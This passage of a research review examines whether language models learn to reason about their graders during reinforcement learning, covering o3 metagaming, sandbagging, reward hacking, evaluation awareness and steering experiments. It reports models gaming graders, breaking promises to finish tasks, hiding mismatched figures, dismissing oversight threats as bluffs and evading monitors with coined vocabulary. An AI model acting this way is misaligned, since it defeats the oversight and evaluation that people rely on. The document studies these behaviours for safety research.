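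To address the rest of the dispute, researchers could run both tests with and without a visible score, in short supervised sessions and in long unsupervised ones. If beliefs about the grader mattered only when a score was visible, the writer's hypothesis would gain support. If they mattered mainly in long sessions, the lack of supervision would be the better explanation.

The researchers would also have to confirm that the model recalls the new belief while it works. Højmark and colleagues found that models often answered correctly when asked directly about the documents' content but failed to bring it up during a task. If the model didn't recall the belief, flexible pursuit of reward would look like a reflex. The documents can also change behaviour simply by drawing attention to a subject. In one of their honesty tests, an early o3 checkpoint broke its promises less often after training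 on either version of the documents, so it is more informative to compare the two trained copies with each other than with the original model.

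## Does reasoning about graders grow during reinforcement learning?

The most detailed evidence that reasoning about graders grows during reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's o3. OpenAI and Apollo Research have published three studies of o3's *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in training. These checkpoints come from training aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. All three studies draw on the same training run, so they provide weaker confirmation than studies of three separate runs would.

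### What the model wrote

The released o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. To find out where such remarks came from, Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran checkpoints from its training on alignment tests, which give a model chances to deceive or cheat, and on OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering work. An AI monitor read the reasoning and flagged passages about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario.

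The model wrote that it was being tested for alignment in 2% of alignment tests at the early checkpoint and 20.6% at the late one. On capability tests, the rate stayed at zero. Metagaming, the broader category, rose on both kinds of test. Training between these checkpoints included no alignment scenarios, so the increases on alignment tests must have carried over from training on other tasks.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because the reasoning stayed about the same length in a test that pressures the model to falsify a log. The model also didn't become significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when asked afterwards, so it seems to have just become more inclined to think about tests.

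The growth also depended on the consequences of the score. In a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, the model learns that it is being evaluated and that a score above some threshold will block its deployment. In a variant, a score below the threshold blocks it. Reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only in the original version. A likely reason is that a high score in the variant serves both the model and its evaluators, so the model has little to work out.

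More reasoning about oversight did not reliably change what the model did. In another test, the model filled in a private survey about powers it might want and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over training, it considered more kinds of oversight and a wider range of guesses about what would earn reward. Its misbehavior rate fluctuated but ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking stayed rare during training.

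The monitor has two weaknesses. It reads only what the model writes, so the count could rise partly because the model began writing down thoughts it had previously left out. It will also miss some of the reasoning, especially late in training, if it doesn't know the vocabulary the model has come to use. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to overseers outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only after extensive manual reading. On the five tests they studied most closely, the model mentioned "Redwood", apparently its word for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, more often than "OpenAI".

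Safety training had very different effects on different tests.

| Test | Metagaming at the end of capability training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the log test, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming fell too. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In the sandbagging test, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

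Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT turns. The two rates aren't comparable because the samples come from different models.

Written metagaming also rose in more recent training runs at OpenAI and in an experiment that gave further capability training to models that had already been through safety training. The researchers have not studied these cases in as much depth as o3, but the results make it less likely that the rise in o3 was a fluke.

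### Following a stray field

Alignment tests give a model many things to consider, including whether the scenario is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* removes most of them by using a prompt that asks for an even number but contains a stray field indicating that odd numbers earn reward. The *gaming rate* is how often the model gives an odd number. It was higher for the late checkpoint than for either the early checkpoint or the released o3, and this held when the researchers reworded the instructions.

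To check whether the model would follow any conspicuous hint, the researchers renamed the field. The model followed it more and more during training when it was called "score" or "grade", but did not follow it when it was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". So training strengthened the model's response to names that sound like reward.

They then told the model that following the field would be misaligned, and also tried a series of increasingly emphatic instructions not to follow it. The late checkpoint still followed the field some of the time.

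Threats worked only partly. In one version, the prompt gave the percentage of responses that would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The model responded somewhat to this percentage but sometimes followed the field even when a check was almost certain. In another version, the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions. The late checkpoint sometimes concluded that this was a bluff, reasoning in one case that "there is no actual human review".

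The researchers acknowledge that the prompt is odd and that a model could reasonably wonder what its author wanted. They read the results as measuring which interpretation the model leans towards and how that changes with training, and they warn against assuming that the model believes everything in the prompt. But the explicit prohibitions remove much of the ambiguity, so the late checkpoint's behaviour under them is the hardest result to attribute to confusion.

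One commenter on the post argued that only a model close to a pure seeker of immediate reward would cheat so openly, because a schemer would avoid giving itself away. If so, the prompt would work like the honest test that Redwood Research proposed. The post's author disagreed, arguing that a model with longer-term aims could also cheat here without much risk to those aims, because the model had been under little pressure to look aligned at this stage and developers don't usually respond to small misdeeds with retraining drastic enough to remove a deeper goal. The author thought nobody could currently tell which kind of reward-seeker this checkpoint was.

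They also suggested why the released o3 followed the field less often: safety training may have removed some of the tendency or only hidden it. Because the released model's reasoning is so explicit about recognizing alignment tests, the author was ready to bet that this recognition is often why it resists, but had not run the experiment that would settle the question. If so, a model may game less often while reasoning about graders just as much.

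### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues wanted a measurement that did not depend on what a model writes or on a hint the model could recognize as a test. Their method, *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*, changes the model's beliefs before the test begins.

They first use a language model to write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One set describes a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A matching set reverses the preferences. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set, then give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and compare the code. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI systems respond, so that neither copy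 can imitate behaviour it has read about.

An earlier version failed because it described only one party's preference. The researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, using documents about a fictional European law that required list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might adopt a grader's preferred style because it assumes users like it too. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences rules this out.

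Let $f$ be a coding style, $\neg f$ its alternative, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often style $f$ appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader prefers $f$ and the other party prefers the alternative. Suppose that copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the opposite copy uses them in 40%. The gap is then 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the other party would have a negative gap. A gap of zero is harder to read, since it could mean that the model ignores both parties, weighs them equally or has forgotten the documents.

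A style that already appears in 95% of programs can't become much more common, so the researchers use differences in log-odds when they average over several styles. In the example, 90% has log-odds of 2.2 and 40% has log-odds of −0.4, so the difference is 2.6.

To validate the method, they trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and checked whether the gaps revealed which was which. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified all three models correctly every time. The grader-pleasing model, for example, favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had leaned that way more strongly, so the method detected the direction of the change but would have misidentified whom this model had been trained to please.

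### The gap in o3

For o3, Højmark and colleagues compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law, using four checkpoints and three pairs of coding styles. Testing every pairing in both directions required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to everything it had read. Results were less consistent within individual task sets, and in one that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

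Coding style is harmless, so a repeat of the experiment used honesty instead. The new documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model was then tested on a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise.

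| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the right-hand condition, the documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, but the late checkpoint still kept its promise 91% of the time. It followed the grader whether the grader favoured lying or honesty. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before reading any documents. Telling the model that graders reward finishing changed little, perhaps because it already expected this. Its behaviour changed a great deal when it was told that graders reward honesty. A version of the log falsification test showed the same pattern of a small gap early and a large one late.

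The growth could reflect more frequent recall of the documents, since the late checkpoint mentioned their contents more often than the early one, even in reasoning of similar length. The researchers therefore repeated the coding analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. The growth remained, but on ten of the 14 task sets this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, so the check is weak. Another possible explanation is that "grader" is closer in meaning to programming than "user" or "leadership", so a better programmer thinks of it more readily. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they have not done so. The honesty results are harder to explain this way.

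### Prompts that gave a different answer

Højmark and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of stating everyone's preferences in the prompt. Both checkpoints usually sided with the grader, but the late one did not do so more reliably. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the grader's advantage over users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while its advantage over OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48. When they appeared in the higher-priority developer messages, the grader's advantages were larger at the early checkpoint. On five further prompt-based tests, including one like the toy environment, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

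Other evidence was also mixed. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, about the same share of each checkpoint's transcripts (30% to 32%) included a stated aim of satisfying a grader. But the late checkpoint searched its files for grading scripts more often and did more metagaming.

The researchers think this happens because the late checkpoint is more likely to reason that a prompt about conflicting preferences may be a test, and then to reason about what the tester wants. In one transcript, it considered trying to please OpenAI's leadership even if that meant a lower grade. The researchers found few cases this clear. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its preferences.

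This explanation is plausible but partly circular, because one of the researchers' reasons for distrusting the prompts is that the prompts don't show the growth they expected. The prompt method had passed its own validation by recovering the preferences of models they had instructed to favour one party. They had also revised the documents and the training recipe many times to make the document method work. The document results probably still deserve more weight, since nothing in the final prompt reveals the test, and a search of about 80,000 responses found only one that questioned whether the planted information was genuine. But the reported probability of growth, which rounds to 1.000 for each comparison with the grader, accounts for sampling noise but not for the choice of method.

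According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that unwritten reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, a group of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers.

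Many of these agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, and the codes alone would have been enough. The agents spent so long trying to understand the scorer because they were mistaken about it, and a simpler cheat would have scored higher with less work. The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, so it shows how far reasoning about the grader can go in current models but not what reinforced it.

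### What could have caused the growth

If a way of reasoning becomes much more common during training, and does so on many kinds of task, something in the training probably favours it. In the replicator equation, that something is the reward gap $D$, which combines a difference in accuracy with a difference in what grader errors add. The growth curve depends only on the total. A rise from 2% to 20.6% is an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds, and with a constant gap of 0.05 it takes about 51 time units. The timing would be identical in each of these cases:

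| Effect on accuracy | Effect of grader errors | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| +0.05 | None | 0.05 |
| −0.05 | +0.10 | 0.05 |

In the middle row, thinking about the grader makes the work better and the grader's mistakes contribute nothing. The real 2% and 20.6% come from tests the model never trained on, so they can't give an estimate of $D$ in o3's training. But even a perfect record of how often the model reasoned about graders in its training tasks would fit every row equally well. To tell the rows apart, researchers would also need to know how often the work was actually correct with and without that reasoning.

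Successful hacking was rare in o3's run, which is evidence against false positives as the cause of the growth. It is weaker evidence against wrongful rejections, because nobody would record those as hacks. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because keeping track of the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function, which would include an accurate one. They don't attribute the growth to grader errors.

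Their work on two models trained by Redwood Research comes closest to testing flawed graders. Redwood had graded programming tasks with unit tests that the models could edit, a very large blind spot, and both models learned to edit them. The grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

That result fits the idea that exploitable graders teach models to care about graders. But Højmark and colleagues compared each hacker with the original model, which had none of Redwood's training. Reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with tests the models couldn't edit, might also have widened the gap. This is a serious possibility because o3's gap grew during a run in which successful hacks were rare. Without a third model trained on protected tests, we can't tell how much of the jump from 33 to 86 came from the blind spot and how much came from the training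 itself.

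## Does reasoning about the grader raise reward?

Attempts in which the model reasons about the grader can earn more reward than others even if the reasoning has no effect on reward. Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts are at oddly worded tasks with a lenient grader, and the wording makes the model think about the grader in 160 of them. The other 800 are at ordinary tasks, and the model thinks about the grader in 80 of those. Average reward is 0.9 on the odd tasks and 0.5 on the ordinary ones, whether or not the model thinks about the grader. The attempts in which it does then average 0.77 and the rest average 0.52, a gap of 0.25 that comes entirely from the mix of tasks.

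Comparing attempts at the same task solves this problem but leaves another. Some attempts go badly, and a model in trouble may start thinking about the tests. Here are 100 invented attempts at one task:

| Attempt | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goes smoothly, no thought of the grader | 60 | 1.00 |
| Gets stuck, no thought of the grader | 20 | 0.10 |
| Gets stuck, thinks about the tests | 20 | 0.30 |

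Thinking about the tests triples the reward of attempts that get stuck, although it looks harmful when all attempts are compared: those that do it average 0.30, and the others average about 0.78. Both kinds of stuck attempt earn less than the overall average of 0.68, but those without the thinking fall further below it. Over many attempts, training would therefore probably shift the model towards thinking about the tests when it gets stuck. Selection depends on how the reasoning affects reward at the point where the model could either use it or not.

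To measure that effect, researchers have to intervene. They could run the same model on the same tasks twice, once normally and once with its reasoning about the grader suppressed, and score both runs with the training grader. If a share $q$ of normal attempts contains this reasoning, and it raises their reward by $e$ on average, suppressing it lowers the overall average by $qe$. For example, if a tenth of normal attempts contain the reasoning and suppressing it lowers the overall average by 0.02, then it adds 0.20 on average to the attempts that contain it.

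The researchers would also need an independent check of the work. If the reward fell but the work was just as good, the reasoning had raised the reward because of the grader's errors, either by winning undeserved credit or by avoiding wrongful rejection. If the work also got worse, the reasoning had been at least partly useful for the task. The researchers would also need to suppress something irrelevant for comparison, because any interference with the model might lower its reward.

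### Finding a grader in the activations

Anthropic came closest to this experiment with a version of Claude Mythos 5. The model rarely wrote about graders in its coding tasks, so the researchers looked for grader awareness in its activations, using a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns activations into short descriptions. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's text in each transcript and flagged any description that suggested awareness of a grader. A Claude model then read the flagged descriptions with the nearby text and a summary of the task. It judged whether the transcript showed unwritten grader awareness, and whether Mythos 5 only registered the grader (nominal) or considered how to satisfy it (exploitative).

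To check these verdicts, the researchers built *probes*, which measure how strongly activations point in a chosen direction. They found a direction by comparing the model's activations at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" with those at the end of a longer version, such as one adding that an AI judge will grade the style. They then measured how closely the activations at the same 50 tokens matched that direction. Transcripts that the first method had flagged scored higher on the probes. A third method, which breaks activations into many separate features, failed to detect grader awareness. Anthropic suspects that the concept is too complex for this method.

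Almost all the exploitative awareness occurred in environments that Anthropic had classed as high-risk for exploitation of AI graders. In those environments, both exploitative and nominal awareness grew during training, but nominal awareness grew more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning, looking for references to instructions that didn't exist, also found an increase, but it flagged far fewer transcripts. Metagaming also grew during training in OpenAI's o3.

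A positive reward gap would produce this pattern. But the high-risk environments also have different prompts and goals, so the pattern is only a correlation.

### Turning the awareness down

The researchers then used *steering*, which adds a direction to a model's activations or subtracts one from them while the model writes. They subtracted three directions in turn, representing coding in a graded training environment, exploiting an AI judge, and using a style that exploits an AI judge. They kept the change small enough that output quality barely suffered. For comparison, they also steered with a direction unrelated to grading, taken from two sentences about a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

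They tracked three habits that they believed graders had encouraged:

- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls
- advertising the model's own good conduct
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions

Steering against grader awareness made these habits less common in high-risk environments. It also lowered the *behavioural reward*, the part of the reward that depends on an AI grader's assessment of the model's behaviour. The code seemed to change much less than its presentation, although the researchers did not measure other effects.

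This is the most direct evidence that representing a grader raises a frontier model's reward. It also suggests that grader errors are the reason, since Anthropic doubts that the habits are desirable and AI judges are known to overrate style. But without an independent score for the work, we can't rule out that some of the lost reward was deserved. For instance, a user might want to know which decisions were judgement calls.

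Steering is also imprecise. Reward fell most with the most specifically targeted direction, presumably the one about style. Subtracting that direction might weaken the style that pleases the judge, even if the style doesn't depend on thinking about a judge. This objection applies less to the direction that mentions only training and grading, but that direction also combines two ideas, being in training and being graded.

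Anthropic reported no steering results for low-risk environments. If reward fell similarly there, that would suggest that the steering disrupts something more general, or that thinking about a grader helps even when the grader is hard to exploit. The version Anthropic studied also differed from the released model in ways that could have changed the results considerably.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewrote some training prompts to sound more like real users and added parts of the software that surrounds the model in ordinary use. The three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must contribute to the habits. The look of a training prompt could reflexively trigger a style that has earned reward before.

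The results of both experiments could hold for the same model. It might have learned the style partly in response to familiar prompts and partly in response to its awareness of being graded. In that case, measuring the reward gap based on awareness would capture only part of the reward the style earns.

### Other Claude models

Anthropic had already found some grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8. *Deconstruct* (2026), a commentary on that model's system card, objects to the statement that the model "speculated" about how to "satisfy a grader". It argues that this wording blames the model for a reward its designers specified badly. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't explain why the model represented the grader instead of just learning a reflex.

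Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes, which found, among other behaviours, attempts to satisfy inferred grading criteria instead of the requested task. One case from monitoring inside the company shows how this could raise reward. On a multiple-choice finance question, the model calculated 3,300, which was not among the options. It guessed the answer in the key, chose $3,600, and left out the figures that would have exposed the mismatch. If the key was wrong, the model could have matched it only by guessing.

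The same model also represented graders outside training. It once used a forbidden command to fetch a web page, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it was considering how a grader would see this. It could not earn any reward there, so such thoughts can persist without direct benefit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a much larger count of written grader awareness. An AI rater read transcripts from throughout reinforcement learning and ignored references to grading when the prompt had mentioned it. In long agentic coding episodes, where the model uses tools over many steps, most transcripts showed grader awareness at the start of training. Because longer episodes showed it much more often than shorter ones, and episode lengths changed during training, Anthropic tracked long and short episodes separately and found that the rates stayed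 fairly constant.

This is some evidence against a large, steady reward gap for written awareness in that run. In the growth equations, a given gap changes the share of attempts containing the reasoning fastest when that share is about half, so a steady gap should have been easy to see. The gap may have been positive in some environments and negative in others, or the model may have reasoned about graders more without writing it down. Whatever made the awareness so common had mostly taken effect before this stage of training.

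Successful cheating can't explain much of it either. Anthropic estimated that, in a large family of agentic coding environments, about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes earned reward by finding answers, reference solutions or hidden tests outside the task's own materials. But this estimate doesn't count gains like the one found in Mythos 5, where the model impressed an AI judge with its presentation.

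By the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, attention had turned to *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's judge linked internal signs of this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

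A small outside experiment suggests that models can behave better when they think they are being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative. If a training grader had rewarded the cheating, a model that reacted like Fable 5.2 would have lost reward by thinking about being evaluated.

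### Steering towards an automated grader

Anthropic noted that the opposite intervention, steering a model towards grader awareness, would test whether this makes it cheat more. In September 2026, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reported a related experiment on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers built a steering direction from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that a script would verify the answer and in the other that a human would evaluate it.

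Steering towards the script made the model more willing to kill or spy in two test scenarios. In text-based games, it made the model more violent and power-seeking but less deceptive. The results for cheating were mixed. In a chess test, steering towards the script made the model think more about cheating but not cheat more often. On a set of impossible coding tasks, steering towards the *human*, not the script, increased hacking, though the researchers have less confidence in that result.

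The effect on scores was mixed as well. On 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, graded by hidden tests, steering in either direction made no significant difference. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, steering towards the script lowered the score. The model sometimes worked out the right answer, decided that the question looked like trivia, and gave the popular wrong answer because it expected the answer key to contain it. In these cases, reasoning about the grader lost reward because the model guessed wrong about the grader.

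A commenter pointed out that the prompts had changed both the grader and what it rewarded. The script checked whether the answer was correct, while the human judged its overall quality. The direction might therefore represent what the grader rewards as much as who the grader is. The commenter built a separate direction for each difference, removed the overlap between them, and repeated some of the tests. In the table, the first figure is for mild steering towards the human or overall quality, and the second is for mild steering towards the machine or correctness. The last column shows how far answers favoured a stated grading rule over general quality.

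| Direction | Kills in the test scenario | Favouring the grading rule over quality |
|---|---|---|
| Both differences together | 54% → 88% | 13 → 23 |
| Who grades | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 |
| What the grader rewards | 56% → 78% | 18 → 15 |
| Random direction | 66% → 72% | 18 → 17 |

The killing seems to depend on what the grader rewards, while the pursuit of the grading rule seems to depend on who the grader is. The second result is more relevant here because it suggests that a model can favour the rule at the expense of quality when it expects a machine to grade it. With stronger steering, however, the random direction changed rates of harmful behaviour by as much as 46 points, so only the results from mild steering are a reliable guide to those rates.

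The same criticism applies to Anthropic's steering, because its prompts also changed several things at once, including whether the model was in training, whether it faced a judge and whether it was exploiting one. Varying these separately would show whether the lost reward depended on knowing about a grader or on a willingness to please it.

The Qwen study also didn't measure reward during training, and one of its researchers doubts that the model thinks much about graders. That researcher's best guess is that the changes come almost entirely from learned bad habits that certain contexts trigger. Another commenter replied that this might not hold for frontier models, which reason about graders far more openly.

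### Is talk of the grader a rationalisation?

Some researchers suspect that models mention graders mainly to justify what they were already inclined to do. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results trains a model to finish the task. If finishing requires breaking a rule, the model has to reconcile that inclination with its training to be helpful and honest. It can do so by reasoning that "the grader probably wants this", which can excuse almost any action.

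Some reasoning does look like this. Models occasionally conclude that a grader must reward breaking an explicit rule, even after correctly working out what the task was and how the grader would score it. A model trying to predict the grader accurately would have little reason to replace a good prediction with a much worse one.

A case from Mythos 5's testing suggests the opposite. A coding agent found the finished reference solution in its project's history and copied from it, which the task did not forbid. Its written reasoning described one choice as sensible engineering. Anthropic reports that a description of the agent's activations at that point referred to reasoning that "must appear as 'good engineering practice'" and not just as matching the grader. If that description is accurate, the agent seems to have made the choice because of the grader and used good engineering as an excuse.

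The steering result is also hard to explain if thoughts about the grader are only an excuse added afterwards, because suppressing an excuse that does nothing shouldn't lower the reward. But an excuse can also change behavior. If a model tends to avoid a shortcut, reasoning that the grader wants the shortcut could make the model more likely to use it. Training would then reinforce the excuse whenever the shortcut raised the reward, even if the model had learned nothing accurate about its grader.

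The excuse explanation also doesn't easily account for the habits that Anthropic suppressed. A harmless habit, such as announcing that instructions have been followed, would hardly need an excuse. It seems more likely that the representation of a grader helped prompt such habits directly.

Anthropic has also trained an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 on a large and varied set of real reward hacks. The model pursued reward even by harmful and deceptive means, and it showed much more grader awareness. It seemed well behaved when nothing suggested a reward or a grader. This suggests that cues about grading affect the model's actions as well as its explanations. The result doesn't show that the model reasons its way to each hack, because the cues could trigger habits it learned in graded tasks.

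A commenter on the Qwen study proposed preventing a model from writing any sentence about graders or tests, then comparing its behaviour with unrestricted attempts at the same tasks. If the sentences don't affect what the model does, both behaviour and reward should stay the same. If they carry useful predictions or remove hesitation, reward should fall. To tell whether prediction or reduced hesitation is responsible, researchers could let the model keep the sentences but give it false information about what the grader rewards. A model that relies on prediction would change its behaviour to match the false information and lose reward, while one that only needs an excuse to act should behave much as before.

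## Does it pay to think about a grader that makes no mistakes?

Thinking about a grader can raise a model's reward even if the grader is always right. Requests leave things out, and a model that first considers how someone would check the work may fill the gaps better than one that starts writing immediately.

### A vague request with fair tests

Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of email addresses. The user wants "Ana@site.org" and "ana@site.org" to count as the same address but doesn't say so. The hidden tests check for this, and they accept every program that does what the user wants and reject all others.

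When the model starts writing immediately, it chooses the right reading, which is to ignore capitalization, in only half of its attempts. When it first reasons about what the tests might cover, it often considers capitalization and chooses the right reading 70% of the time. The extra reasoning distracts it slightly, so it makes a few more coding mistakes.

| Reasoning in the attempt | Chooses the right reading | Codes that reading correctly | Average reward |
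|---|---|---|---|
| Starts writing immediately | 50% | 90% | 0.45 |
| Asks what the tests might cover | 70% | 88% | 0.616 |

The reward gap is 0.166, and all of it comes from better work.

The model could also have asked what the user would want. If that question also led to the right reading 70% of the time, thinking about the tests would have no advantage. With a perfect grader, the two questions have the same answer, so asking about the tests earns more reward only if that question is easier to answer. It may well be easier for a model that has practised on thousands of test suites but has seldom dealt with users who keep mailing lists. But if training also teaches the model to think about users, the gap will shrink.

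### Formats, edge cases and knowing when to stop

Required formats work similarly. A user who plans to load a table into accounting software needs dates in the format the software accepts, and a fair grader would reject any other. A model that expects a program to check its table has a reason to look for clues about the format.

Edge cases can matter more. Suppose 30% of a model's first drafts fail on an empty list, and the rest are correct. If the thought "hidden tests probably include an empty list" leads the model to find and fix two thirds of those failures, its average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Even with a length penalty of 0.01, the net gain is 0.19, and the user also gets better code.

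An agent also has to decide when it has finished. If someone asks it to fix a login bug, it could stop after the first successful login, or go on to check other browsers and expired passwords. Stopping early may leave part of the bug unfixed, while continuing takes time and may break something else. The agent can find a reasonable place to stop by asking what a reviewer would check.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI suggest that metagaming may be broadly useful for earning high reward, and that large amounts of reinforcement learning might therefore select for it in capable models. Such gains would help explain why metagaming grew in o3 while successful hacking stayed rare, but they don't show that o3's reasoning was mostly of this helpful kind. In one transcript the researchers quote, o3 thinks about hidden tests while working on an impossible coding task and wonders whether they would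 catch its way around the requirements.

### Is an unstated requirement a grader error?

Someone could object that the email tests do make a mistake. The request never mentioned capital letters, so a program that compares addresses exactly as typed is a reasonable answer, and the tests reject it. The tests are perfect if a good output is one that does what the user wanted, but they produce many false negatives if a good output only has to follow a reasonable reading of the request.

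The reward gap is the same under both definitions, but its two parts change:

| Definition of a good output | Difference in accuracy | Difference from grader errors | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what the user wanted | +0.166 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Follows any reasonable reading | −0.02 | +0.186 | 0.166 |

Under the second definition, 90% of the immediate attempts are good, compared with 88% of the attempts that consider the tests. The latter earn more reward only because the tests wrongly reject fewer of their programs.

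So the claim that extra reward comes only from grader errors is true by definition if every requirement missing from the prompt counts as an error. Defining errors this broadly makes the claim much less interesting. It would also group the email tests, which reward exactly what the user needs, with tests that accept a lookup table.

A more useful criterion is whether a careful person could have worked out the requirement from the request, its context and ordinary practice. Such a person might well think to handle capital letters in email addresses. Nobody could work out an arbitrary function name that appears only in the hidden tests, so a grader that rejects a working program for using another name has made an error. Many cases will fall between these two.

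### What happens when the gap is zero?

Now suppose that thinking about the grader makes no difference to average reward. Training then won't consistently make it more or less common. If 30% of attempts contained such thoughts at the start, roughly 30% may still contain them at the end, because training removes a useless habit only if the habit lowers reward. A small length penalty would be enough to do that, since these thoughts make attempts longer.

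The share of attempts that mention the grader can also change by chance. If four attempts in a group of 16 mention the grader, and eight of the 16 succeed for unrelated reasons, then on average two of the four will succeed. But exactly two succeed in only 43% of such groups. In the other 57%, the update makes the habit more or less common. These changes cancel out on average over many runs, but may not within one run. In the simplest biological model of genetic drift, a variant with no advantage and a share of 30% has a 30% chance of eventually taking over the population.

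The training algorithm itself may make some ways of reasoning more common, even when they earn no more reward than others. Researchers have tested this by replacing the grader with a coin toss, which gives every way of reasoning the same expected reward.

### Training on coin tosses

In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. In one run, each response had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, whatever it contained. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points in a run that rewarded correct answers.

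The model also wrote Python code more often while working on problems. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output and wrote that down. Before training, 65% of its responses contained such code, and training with random rewards eventually raised the share to 95.6%. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time before training, compared with at most 35% for those without it, so writing more code could plausibly raise accuracy. Shao and colleagues tested this by making the untrained model start every response with a statement that it would use Python. That alone raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

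Other models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Llama models and the base version of OLMo2 never wrote code in this way, and in some other models, answers that used code were wrong more often.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, GRPO's cap on the credit from a single step. The cap is typically a 20% relative increase in a token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.80 can therefore rise to 0.96 before it reaches the cap, while one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this makes the average update favour what the model already does often, even when the rewards carry no information. When they turned clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

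If Shao and colleagues are right, clipping could also strengthen an already common habit of thinking about the grader, but it would do little for a rare one. This is an extrapolation, because they counted Python code, not thoughts about graders.

### Disputes over the cause

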